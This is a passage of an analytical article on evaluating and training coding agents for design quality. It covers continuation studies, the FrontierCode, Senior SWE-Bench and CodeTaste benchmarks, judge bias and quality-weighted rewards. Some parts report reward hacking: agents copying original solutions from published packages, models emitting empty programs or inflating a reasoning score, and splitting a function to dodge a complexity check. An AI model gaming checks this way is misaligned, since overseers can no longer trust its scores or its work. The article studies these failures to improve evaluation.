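Agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code, and it was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. On the first task, where both attempts start from identical code, their success rate was 1.8 points higher, so random variation between runs can't account for the later loss. If success also requires passing all the earlier tests, the gap on later tasks grows to 14.0 points.

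Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs by whether the agent's code still passed the earlier tests when the new task began:

| Agent's code at the start of the task | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass, on developers' code | The same, on agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |
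| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |

In 68% of the pairs, the agent's code was already failing earlier tests. Agents almost never repaired these failures, which they could not see and were not told to fix. The failures also interfered with the new task. One agent, asked to make a library accept a patch file as a string, split the string into lines in a way that lost the line endings. For the next task, it reused that faulty logic in another part of the library and failed again, but it passed when it started from the developers' code.

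When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Without the few tasks that were already done before the agent started or could not be checked, agents succeeded 2.7 points more often on their own code than on the developers' (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave is mainly broken behaviour, and that agent code that keeps earlier tests passing is as good a starting point as the developers' own.

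They also looked for signs of poor structure in this group by measuring six properties of the earlier change, including its size, its complexity and how many other parts of the program depended on it. None predicted the cases in which the agent failed only on its own code, but there were just 36 such cases, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Simpler code was associated with more cases in which the agent succeeded only on its own version, which suggests structure may have some influence.

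### How far the result reaches

This comparison is the strongest evidence against the view that untidy structure is the main drawback of agent-written code. Both versions were tested on the same tasks, and the outcome was measured directly instead of inferred from a metric.

The claim of no disadvantage is best supported on the stricter measure, which also requires the earlier tests to pass. When only solving the new task counts, the estimate is a loss of 1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. A loss of three points is therefore possible, which would be more than half the average loss across all the pairs.

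The agents may also have succeeded because the tasks left little room for bad design. The sequences in the group that passed the earlier tests were easier, since agents solved 54.3% of those tasks when they started from the developers' code, compared with 23.7% in the other group. The changes were also small, with a median of 17 changed lines in the developers' patches. An agent inherited at most two earlier changes, while Claude's `main` function grew to 240 lines over eight checkpoints.

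The large share of broken code comes partly from the experiment's set-up. The agents solved only 43% of the first tasks on average, and the sequence continued even when they failed. A real team would often notice that a requested feature didn't work and ask for another attempt. With a stronger model or a good review process, more of the code would pass its tests, and the comparison among passing code would matter more.

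One of the study's own cases is hard to fit into its conclusion. An agent had to make a scheduling library called parse_crontab work under Python 3, which no longer has a function named `xrange`. The developer defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the existing uses of the name. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. When code from later in the project's history used `xrange` again, 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version for a reason unrelated to the task at hand. The agent's patch had behaved correctly, and the failure came from a design choice about where to put the fix.

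### Libraries written for other agents

In the studies so far, an agent either continues its own work or replaces a few functions in someone else's. In LibraryDesignBench, the benchmark from *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent instead designs a whole library, such as one for reading command-line options, and three less capable agents then write programs with it. The benchmark has 15 libraries to design, in four programming languages, and 242 programs to write.

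Each program's score combines correctness and simplicity:

score = (share of tests passed)² × simplicity

Simplicity compares the program with a reference solution that experts wrote using an established library. It averages four ratios, for lines of code, cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and Halstead volume. A program with twice the reference's value on all four measures has a simplicity of 0.5. If it passes 90% of its tests, its score is 0.9² × 0.5 = 0.405, which the researchers would report as 40.5.

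| Library | Tests passed | Simplicity | Score | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 | 48.9 | $0.174 |
| By Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.1% | 62.7 | 47.5 | $0.198 |
| Established human library | 85.4% | 61.5 | 46.6 | $0.240 |
| By GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 58.7 | 45.1 | $0.155 |
| No library | 86.4% | 46.3 | 34.4 | $0.098 |
| By DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.9% | 42.0 | 31.2 | $0.175 |

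The best agent-designed libraries were slightly more useful to other agents than the established ones. But in 11 of the 15 tasks, their designers reproduced the established library's main ideas. A good score therefore shows that an agent can rebuild a sound design, which is easier than inventing one.

The choice of library hardly affected whether the programs worked. The agents passed about 86% of the tests even without a library, but they wrote longer and more complicated programs. Programs built on DeepSeek's libraries were even more complicated. Tests of the finished programs would have shown almost none of the difference between a good library and a bad one.

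Orlanski and colleagues examined 810 programs that were longer than the reference and failed some tests. They attributed the extra code to rigid or wordy interfaces in 64% of cases and to missing features in 14%. A rigid interface almost does what the program needs but can't be adjusted, and a wordy one does it only after a lot of setup code. These design faults gave the next agent more code to write even where a feature already existed.

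More specific guidance helped somewhat. The researchers told GPT-6 Astra to sketch the programs that would use the library before designing it, to include working examples, and to have other agents try it out. Its score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, mostly because the resulting programs were simpler, but the cost of designing each library nearly doubled. Unlike the anti-slop prompt, this guidance had the designer see how its library worked in use.

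A shorter program isn't necessarily easier to maintain, and the researchers don't claim that it is. Their benchmark also favours tasks where a library can save a lot of code. Nobody in the study later modified the libraries or the programs.

### Is the cost in the structure or in broken behaviour?

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they compare different things over different spans.

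| Study | Steps | Comparison for the later work | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SlopCodeBench* | 3 to 8 | None, since agents only extend their own code | Structure of the code, tests passed |
| Patel and colleagues (CodeThread) | 2 | Human functions or agent functions | Whether the next issue is solved |
| Pan and colleagues | 3 | Developers' patches or agent's patches | Whether the next task is solved and earlier tests pass |
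| *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* | 2 | Human library, agent library or none | Correctness and simplicity of new programs |

The sharpest conflict is between CodeThread and Pan and colleagues' study of three-task sequences. Both examine agent code that passes the existing tests, but CodeThread finds a loss of about 5.5 points and Pan and colleagues find no clear loss. One possible reason is that the agent functions in CodeThread are exactly where the next issue needs a change, so any oddity in them is likely to matter, whereas about a quarter of the later tasks in the three-task sequences were unrelated to the earlier ones.

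Training data could also favour the human code in CodeThread. Its tasks come from benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where contamination is a known problem. A model that has partly memorised the original fix can apply it more easily to the original functions. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the same possible bias in their study, but they used many smaller projects, which may have appeared less in training data.

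When the studies identify why later work fails, the cause is more often a change in the code's behaviour than a tangled structure. In CodeThread, the clearest feature of the troublesome code was that it handled bad input differently, which the existing tests had missed. In the three-task sequences, most of the loss came from features that were already failing. In SlopCodeBench, erosion was almost unrelated to success at the next checkpoint. So there is little evidence that the untidiness static metrics detect makes the next agent fail.

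When agents made one further change to agent-written code that passed its tests, they solved the new task and kept the earlier tests passing about as often as they did on the developers' code. A defender of the structural view could argue that failing tests may be a symptom of bad structure, since tangled code makes it easy to break one feature while adding another. The result is evidence against this over a single change, but nobody has run the same comparison over eight or twenty changes, the span over which technical debt is supposed to build up.

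Poor design may also cause harm that these studies barely measured. Poorly designed libraries led to longer programs with the same pass rate, and agents spent a little more on eroded code. People may be affected more than agents. Patel and colleagues considered having human developers do the second step, but decided they could not recruit enough of them.

Based on their results, Pan and colleagues advise teams to run the tests from earlier tasks after every agent change, and say that protecting later maintenance does not require reviewing the code for style or structural drift. The testing advice is well supported, and a test-based reward could apply it by giving an agent several tasks in a row and rerunning all the tests each time. The claim about review goes further than evidence from two or three small changes can support. A team that skipped that review would have accepted the agent's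 patch to `parse_crontab`, which passed every test until someone used `xrange` again.

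## Grading for taste: maintainers' rubrics and judge panels

A careful reviewer might have caught the `parse_crontab` problem. Taste-based evaluation is meant to provide similar judgement without a person reading every patch. Experienced engineers write down what they would look for in a good patch, and programs and judge models check each patch against those criteria. The grade is supposed to reflect whether those engineers would approve of the code, not only whether it works.

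### How FrontierCode scores a patch

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released the benchmark FrontierCode in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers built its 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. An agent receives the project's guidelines for tests, formatting and style, along with a short description of the task. It has to infer everything else from the code, as a human contributor would.

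The maintainer also writes a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria for grading the patch. The criteria cover six qualities:

| Quality | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Hidden tests must pass on the patched code |
| No damage to existing features | Commands that exercise the existing code must finish without errors |
| Clean build and formatting | The project's own build and style checks must succeed |
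| Useful tests | The agent's own tests must fail on the old code |
| Limited scope | The patch must stay within certain files and a certain size |
| Code quality | A judge model checks the patch against a written criterion |

Running the agent's tests on the old code shows whether they can detect the fault. A test that passes both before and after the fix would not catch the fault if it came back. But this check is easy to pass, because a test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code whatever else it tests.

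Scope limits can restrict which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A judge model can also check that a change stays inside one function. These limits catch an agent that rewrites unrelated files while fixing a bug.

Hidden tests for open-ended tasks need some flexibility, or they reject working patches for using a different name than the test expects, as the `get_annotation` test did. Cognition therefore built a tool that has a language model edit the test to match the names in the patch, then runs the edited test normally. This prevents some false negatives, but the model could also loosen a test so much that a faulty patch passes.

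The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A criterion is a blocker if failing it would stop the maintainer from merging the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

A rubric for the exporter task from earlier might make correct output in all three formats a blocker with a weight of 5, and give a weight of 3 to keeping the clean-up code in one place and 2 to clear names. An exporter with correct output and clear names but duplicated clean-up code scores 7 out of 10, or 70%. If the maintainer also makes duplication a blocker, the same exporter scores 0, whatever the weights are.

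Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tests the rubric on a lazy or wrong solution that might still score well, and on a valid solution that differs from the reference. The rubric is too loose if it passes the first and too strict if it fails the second. Cognition also has Devin look for ways to cheat. The author then writes four more solutions aimed at different scores between 0 and 100%, to check that the rubric separates good patches from mediocre ones.

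### Two versions that print the same warning

In one task, the agent works on jsonschema, a C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. It must then use this function for every warning in the project.

Some of the warnings run over several lines, and the rubric requires the whole message to go through the new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function only for the first line. It sent the rest directly to `std::cerr`, the C++ name for standard error. With the messages shortened, the two versions look like this:

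```cpp
// Accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it only with older tools.\n";

// Rejected
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only with older tools.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the output can't distinguish them. But if the maintainers later make `LOG_WARNING()` write to a log file, the accepted version will send the whole warning there, while the rejected one will send only the first line and still print the second on the screen. Somebody would then have to find and edit every leftover line.

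The criterion is a blocker, so the rejected patch scores 0, the same as one that doesn't compile. The rule is defensible because the task was meant to put all warnings behind one function, and the agent did only part of this. But in an ordinary review, the maintainer would probably leave one comment and the contributor would fix the problem in a few minutes. METR's maintainers estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, which a zero on FrontierCode doesn't show.

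### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

Cognition sorts the original 150 tasks into three nested sets. Extended contains all 150, Main the hardest 100, and Diamond the hardest 50. Lu and colleagues emphasise the Diamond results, where the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. These scores imply that it averaged about 71% on the 100 tasks outside Diamond, so the headline score is low in large part because Diamond contains only the hardest tasks.

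A revision, version 1.1, kept sets of 100 and 150 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it also gave a score of 0 to any run that looked up the solution online. In October, Cognition released a harder successor. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) draws its tasks from 55% more repositories and has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Cognition published scores on both versions for eight models:

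| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

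All eight score lower on version 2.0 because its tasks are harder. Their scores also span 28 points instead of 11. The best evidence of progress over time comes from the older versions. If the version 1.1 scores are for the Main set, the one Epoch AI charts, the top score rose from 34.3% in June to 54.6% in October. The rules changed in between, so the size of the rise is approximate.

Part of the added difficulty in version 2.0 is what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning correctness conditions that a careful agent should infer. For example, a request describes a bug in one part of the code, and the same bug exists in a similar part that the request doesn't mention. An agent that fixes only the first leaves a functional fault, which a wider set of tests could catch. The lower scores on version 2.0 therefore don't show that models have worse taste than version 1.1 suggested. A zero on FrontierCode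 can come from broken behaviour or poor design, so its scores can't show how often working code fails on design alone.

### Separating working code from tasteful code

Senior SWE-Bench reports the two separately. Snorkel AI, a company that helps AI labs build training data and environments, released the benchmark in July 2026 with researchers from Princeton University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, and most come from pull requests by engineers with at least 100 earlier contributions to the same project. Each request is written like a message from a colleague and leaves the technical choices to the agent.

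A patch has to clear six gates:

- **Verifiers:** tests that the experts wrote in advance must pass.
- **Validation:** on feature tasks, tests that an agent writes for this particular patch must also pass.
- **Rubric:** a judge model must find that the patch meets criteria specific to the task.
- **Bloat:** the patch must not add too much unnecessary code.
- **Codebase practice:** the patch must fit the project's style, patterns, libraries and level of documentation.
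- **Relative taste:** the patch must compare acceptably with an expert's solution in its approach, tidiness and craftsmanship.

The basic solve rate is the share of runs that pass the first two gates, and the tasteful solve rate is the share that pass all six.

The validation agent is needed because loosely worded requests allow many working solutions. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), Henry Ehrenberg, who leads the project, describes a task in which the coding agent must add multi-step jobs to Harbor, a framework for running evaluations. The original developer had the program look for a folder named `steps`, but `phases` would have worked just as well. An expert writes a recipe listing what the tests must check, such as that the steps run in order. The validation agent reads the patch, finds the folder name it uses and writes a test script for that name. Before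 using a task, Snorkel AI checks that this process accepts the expert's solution and rejects an empty patch, each in three out of three runs.

Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score each patch for codebase practice and relative taste, and the benchmark averages their scores. The judges are supposed to apply the project's standards instead of their own. If a project doesn't document every function, a patch shouldn't lose points for leaving out comments. A patch passes with any score above 2 out of 5, which Ehrenberg compares to getting better than a D, so the panel is meant to reject only clearly poor code.

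The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* page listed 23 models in late November 2026. Dividing a model's tasteful rate by its basic rate gives the share of its working solutions that are also tasteful:

| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Tasteful share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
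| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5% | 2.1% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |

The share rose sharply between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Since then it has fluctuated without a clear trend. The percentages are consistent with one attempt at each of about 90 to 95 tasks, so the figure for Opus 4.8 is based on about 42 working solutions and could be off by 14 points either way. The jump from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is too large to be mostly luck, but the later differences among the Opus models could be.

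Models can get better at design even if the share stays flat. Opus 5 solved many tasks that Opus 4.8 couldn't, and if those tasks were harder, good designs for them were probably harder to find too. Even so, Opus 5's basic rate was 17.9 points higher than Opus 4.8's, while its tasteful rate was only 4.2 points higher. More than a third of the working solutions by Opus 5.5, the current leader, fall short of a standard that Ehrenberg describes as conservative.

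These comparisons are valid only within one version of the leaderboard. Ehrenberg reported a tasteful rate of 29.1% for Claude Fable 5 in a mid-July talk, and by early August Snorkel AI listed the same model at 34.7%. He also reported that no model produced a tasteful solution for about half of the tasks, though at least one agent passed the basic checks on most of those. Agents could solve all but about five of the 100 tasks with extra hints, so few seem to be impossible.

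### Choosing what to improve

In both benchmarks, the agent mainly has to add or fix something. Engineers also refactor working code, which means improving its structure without changing what it does. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 large refactorings that human developers carried out in 87 open-source projects. On average, each refactoring changed 92 files and about 2,600 lines.

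An agent gets either a detailed request or an open one. A detailed request explains the refactoring and the reasons for it in about 1,900 characters on average. An open request gives only a general area, in about 38 characters.

Two sorts of automatic rule check the result. Some search for patterns that the refactoring was supposed to introduce, and others search for patterns that it was supposed to remove. An AI agent wrote the rules from the detailed request, and the researchers kept only those that distinguished the old code from the human version. The score, which they call alignment, is:

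alignment = (1 if the project's tests still pass, otherwise 0) × share of rules satisfied

An agent that satisfies 40 of 100 rules scores 40% if the tests still pass and 0 if they don't. The scoring accounts for tests that already failed or that give different results from run to run.

GPT-5.2 was the best of the models tested. Its scores below include small revisions from the conference poster by Thillen and colleagues and from LogicStar's *CodeTaste* page:

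| Request and method | Alignment, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Detailed request | 69.6% |
| Open request, straight to work | 7.9% |
| Open request, plan first | 15.1% |
| Open request, best of several plans | 20.6% |

When given a detailed request, GPT-5.2 made most of the changes the developers had made. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 32.4%, mainly because its changes often broke the tests. It tended to run search-and-replace commands across the whole project, while GPT-5.2 made more targeted edits.

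With an open request, GPT-5.2's score fell by almost 90%. The score nearly doubled when the model wrote a plan and then carried it out in a fresh session. Plans led to larger, project-wide changes, while direct attempts often stopped at surface details. But planning also made the other three models in the original paper break the tests more often. In the last row of the table, a judge model that had seen the detailed request picked the plan closest to what the developers had done. Such a judge isn't available in ordinary use, but a developer could read several plans and choose one.

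The weakness is clearest in the Java testing library Mockito. Its developers had split one large package into five and renamed several classes. The models received the open-ended request "Improve internal organization and naming". Without a plan, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly corrected spelling mistakes in class names. When GPT-5.2 worked from the best of its plans, it created all five packages but skipped the renaming, and it satisfied 29% of the rules.

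Other low scores are weaker evidence about taste. One open-ended request was to refactor the routing system of Bytebase, a database tool. The developers had standardised route names in the web interface. Claude reorganised the routing code on the server and scored 0, though its work fits the request equally well. In the code for Amazon's command-line tool, Claude replaced an outdated testing library in 144 of 178 files. It satisfied only 14.3% of the rules because it imported the new library directly instead of through the project's own wrapper, and Thillen and colleagues concede that this was "a bit harsh".

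The scores on open requests therefore reflect both judgement and guesswork. GPT-5.2 made the same change as the developers and satisfied every rule when a request left little to guess, such as one to modernise type declarations in a Go project. A second human developer given the same 38-character request might also choose a different refactoring from the first, and Thillen and colleagues don't know how high a person would score. The models they tested are also older than most on the Senior SWE-Bench leaderboard, though agents also struggled with large refactorings on *SWE-Bench ProMax*, a later benchmark.

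### More than one good solution

The objection that a single reference solution can't represent all good ones applies most strongly to CodeTaste. FrontierCode addresses it mainly by requiring each author to write a valid alternative solution and loosen the rubric if that solution fails. This check covers only the alternatives the author can think of, and an agent may find others.

Ehrenberg responds by limiting what the tests may require. They can require the behaviour in the request and existing practices that affect how the software works. For instance, a patch would fail if it added a new login system for one page when the project already had one. They can also require general good practice where no reasonable alternative exists, such as splitting a list of 20 million items into pages. They may not require an arbitrary choice such as the folder name `steps`. These limits apply only to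 the tests. The judges still compare each patch with one expert's solution, so designs that are good but unusual depend on the low passing score to pass.

The reference may also be better than what a project would normally accept. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, it differs from the code that the project had merged, often because reviewers found flaws in the merged version. A better reference makes the grading more accurate but the scores harder to interpret. METR could correct for strict reviewers because the same reviewers had also graded human patches. Neither FrontierCode nor Senior SWE-Bench lists a human score on its leaderboard, so Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% doesn't show how far it is from a good engineer.

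### Whose taste?

Engineers often disagree about whether a patch is good enough. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, measured agreement between people who assessed bug fixes. They scored 0.307, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A shared rubric largely resolved the inconsistency. The researchers then gave a judge model rubrics drafted by a model and corrected by an expert. Its verdicts on 115 patches for 48 bugs agreed substantially with the developers' consensus.

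This supports the use of rubrics, but people who follow the same rubric will agree more often even if it reflects one person's habits. FrontierCode openly relies on individual judgment, since each maintainer defines what is mergeable in their own project. Open-source projects work this way in practice, but it means a model's score depends partly on which maintainers Cognition recruited.

Judge models have their own biases and may favour patches from their own model family. Averaging the scores of two judges reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose a Claude model's patch deserves 1.9 out of 5, but the Claude judge adds half a point for familiar style and gives it 2.4. The GPT judge gives it 1.9, so the average is 2.15 and the patch passes. A Gemini patch of the same quality gets 1.9 from both judges and fails.

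The leaderboard doesn't show whether this happens. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have similar basic rates, but 49% of Gemini's working solutions count as tasteful, compared with 60% of Fable's. A biased panel could explain this difference, but so could better code or chance. Snorkel AI says it calibrated the judges against human reviewers. Regrading the same patches with judges from other companies, to see whether the ranking changes, would be a more direct check.

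*The effort halo* found that Faros AI's judge model favoured certain coding styles, but that the bias was stable and hard to exploit. Adding comments, persuasive wording, logging or error handling to the code did not raise its scores, and in several experiments lowered them. Faros AI now treats small score differences as ties. These results are more reassuring for a benchmark than for a reward used to train a model.

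### What outsiders can check

Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but this also means nobody outside can audit them. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro only because it could read them. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode has 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in the same post they apply the 81% only to false positives, with SWE-bench Pro as the comparison. Outsiders can't tell which claim is right. Epoch AI's listing isn't an independent check either, since it takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard.

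Senior SWE-Bench has 50 public tasks, which anyone can inspect, and 50 private ones. Snorkel AI chose the halves so that models at the time scored about the same on both. If a later model does much better on the public half, it has probably seen the answers. All of CodeTaste is public.

Keeping tasks private doesn't stop an agent from finding the original solution during a run. Ehrenberg warns that an agent without access to GitHub can still install a published package of the same project, unpack it and copy the relevant code. Both companies therefore have to check the runs for cheating. When Snorkel AI launched Senior SWE-Bench, it removed 26 tasks from one score for this reason.

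The companies also have a commercial interest in the results. Cognition sells a coding agent and trains its own coding models, and Snorkel AI sells the kind of data that could help a lab score higher. Cognition's ranking doesn't obviously favour its own SWE-2 model, which came third of the eight on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, with competitors' models leading on both. But a company that sells improvements gains from a finding that current models fall short, whichever model comes first. Snorkel AI's academic partners and public tasks give outsiders a way to test that finding, but FrontierCode mostly doesn't offer one.

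Some engineers object to grading code for taste at all. In a Hacker News thread that matt_d opened on Senior SWE-Bench, one commenter called its tasteful solves "codified cargo culting" and argued that customers pay for machines that work, whatever programmers think of their beauty. The `LOG_WARNING()` case is a fair answer, because anyone can see what would go wrong and when. A low mark for craftsmanship is harder to defend this way. Pan and colleagues found that agents could build on working agent code about as well as on the developers' own code, and none of the three benchmarks tracks what happens to a patch after grading. Their scores measure how well code meets the standards of experienced engineers, but nobody has yet tested whether higher-scoring patches are easier to change later.

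## Adding design quality to the reward: static metrics, rubrics and judge models

If a program or a judge model can score the design of a patch, developers can add that score to the reward during training. The agent then has a reason to prefer one passing design over another. The simplest version is

reward = tests + λ × quality

where "tests" is 1 or 0, "quality" is a score from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much quality counts.

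In the exporter task, the starting model writes one passing modular exporter for every two tangled ones, and a reward based only on tests can leave that ratio unchanged. Suppose a scorer gives the modular design 1 and the tangled design 0.5, and λ, the weight on that score, is 0.2. With 1 for passing the tests, the two designs earn 1.2 and 1.1. The best possible model under a drift penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward / β). With β = 0.1, the 0.1 difference in reward multiplies the ratio of modular to tangled exporters by exp(0.1 / 0.1), or about 2.72, raising it from 1:2 to about 1.36:1.

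The result depends heavily on the settings. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a ratio of about 6:1, while raising β to 0.5 instead gives only 0.61:1. The formula also amplifies the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer wrongly rated the tangled exporter 0.5 higher than the modular one, the original settings would turn 1:2 into about 1:5.4.

In GRPO, λ can have less effect than you would expect from these figures. Suppose failures get no credit for quality. In the earlier group of two modular passes, four tangled passes and two failures, the modular attempts get an advantage of +0.71, the tangled ones +0.51 and the failures −1.73, so the agent still learns mainly to pass the tests. But if all eight attempts pass, two modular and six tangled, the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58 for any λ above zero, because the differences in reward and the standard deviation GRPO divides them by both scale with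 λ.

So once the agent has mastered a task, a small quality term can have a large effect, and so can small errors in the score. If a noisy judge gives slightly different scores to eight equally good exporters, GRPO weights those differences as heavily as real ones.

### Counting quality only after the tests pass

Code that does nothing has few faults for a scorer to find. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, ran into this problem when they rewarded a model for quality alone in early experiments. The model learned to produce empty programs or comments. Their method, REAL, therefore mixes the two goals:

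reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Here quality is 1 if an analysis program finds no faults and 0 otherwise, and code that won't run gets −1. For maintainability, the analysis program is MyPy, a Python type checker that reports missing type annotations and operations on mismatched types, such as dividing a string by a number.

Mixing the goals reduces the incentive to write an empty program but can still reward broken code. With α = 0.5, an exporter that runs but fails every test receives a reward of 0.5 if it has no reported faults, the same as a fully working exporter with one missing annotation.

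Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, avoid this by multiplying the quality score by the test result:

reward = format + tests + tests × quality

The format term is 1 if the answer follows the required layout. If any test fails, "tests" is 0 and the quality term disappears, so the model can't make up for broken code with a high score for quality. If every attempt passes, differences in quality still give the model something to learn from.

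The study's quality score rates the model's written reasoning rather than the structure of its code, so the study tests a way of combining rewards but doesn't test a reward for design. A large model wrote an improved and a worsened version of each piece of reasoning, and the scorer, a smaller model, was trained to tell the better from the worse. The model trained with the full reward averaged 57.4% across several coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for one trained without the reasoning score.

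In a revised version of the paper, Fan and colleagues removed the condition and added the reasoning score directly to the reward. The score rose to nearly 1 within 50 training steps, while coding performance stagnated. Multiplying the score by the share of tests passed, so that a program passing half the tests got half the credit, also did worse than requiring every test to pass. In their survey of rewards for software tasks, Masud and colleagues likewise advise making preference-based rewards depend on correct execution where possible.

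This condition doesn't help when the better design passes less often. Suppose, as before, that an agent finishes the modular exporter within its step limit 60% of the time and the tangled one 90% of the time, and that luck decides which attempts finish. With λ = 0.2, the modular design earns 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 on average and the tangled one 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. λ would have to reach 2, twice the value of the tests, for the two designs to earn the same. Giving the agent more steps would be safer than giving credit for unfinished modular attempts, which would again reward tidy code that doesn't work.

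### Training with and without a quality score

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, trained three small models with a quality reward and control versions without it. The runs otherwise followed the same method, so comparing them helps show whether the reward itself affects design.

Their scorer combines existing Python analysis tools with checks that they wrote themselves. It looks for overly complex functions, unused code, missing documentation, careless error handling and security faults, among other issues. Each issue has a weight from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault. If W is the sum of the weights,

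quality = 1 / (1 + W)

A program with no issues scores 1, and a single issue of weight 1 halves its score to 0.5. But adding a tenth issue of the same weight only lowers the score from 0.10 to 0.09. The formula therefore gives a large reward for removing the last issue from nearly clean code and almost none for starting to clean up a messy program.

The full reward was 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality. The models trained on 200 Python problems generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of which included deliberately poor code to improve. Robeyns and Aitchison used new problems because the standard benchmarks were too simple to separate good code from bad. The table gives the results on problems held back from training.

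| Model | Quality score, control → quality reward | Share of tests passed, control → quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

The human comparison is more informative than the quality scores, which had to rise if training worked at all. Human experts compared pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, in random order and without labels, and chose the one with higher code quality. They preferred the solution from the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 pairs (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). Robeyns and Aitchison also say that this model's code was shorter on average, but they give no figures.

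This is good evidence that the reward affects code quality. Without the quality term, the Qwen model wrote code that people liked less and that passed fewer tests, so the lower quality didn't come with better behaviour. The result fits the argument that a test-based reward leaves design to the model's existing habits. It doesn't show that training on tests makes design worse, because the raters compared two trained models and didn't see code from the original.

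OLMo's share of tests passed fell by more than a quarter, although the paper concludes that quality improved without any loss of correctness. The reward's weights may explain the drop. A program with no quality faults that fails every test earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70, while one that passes every test but has a single medium fault, of weight 2.5, earns about 0.64. For a weak model that fails most tests anyway, tidying its code may be easier than fixing it.

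The published examples also show how limited the improvement was. In one, the quality-trained Qwen model computes an outdated type of cryptographic hash of the input, stores it in a variable and never uses it, although the scorer is supposed to catch both that type of hash and unused variables. The experts judged short, self-contained functions, so the study doesn't show whether such a reward would help an agent decide which file a pricing rule belongs in.

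### Raising the score without improving the design

A fault-counting reward can also teach an agent to hide faults. Suppose the tangled exporter has 11 branching conditions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 12, and the scorer treats any function above 10 as a medium fault. The agent could cut the function in half:

```python
def export(report, fmt):
    state = _export_part_1(report, fmt)         # first half of the old code
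    return _export_part_2(report, fmt, state)   # second half of the old code
```

The two halves have complexities of 6 and 7, so the warning disappears. The clean-up code still appears three times, and both halves still handle all three formats. A reader now also has to work out what `state` carries from one half to the other.

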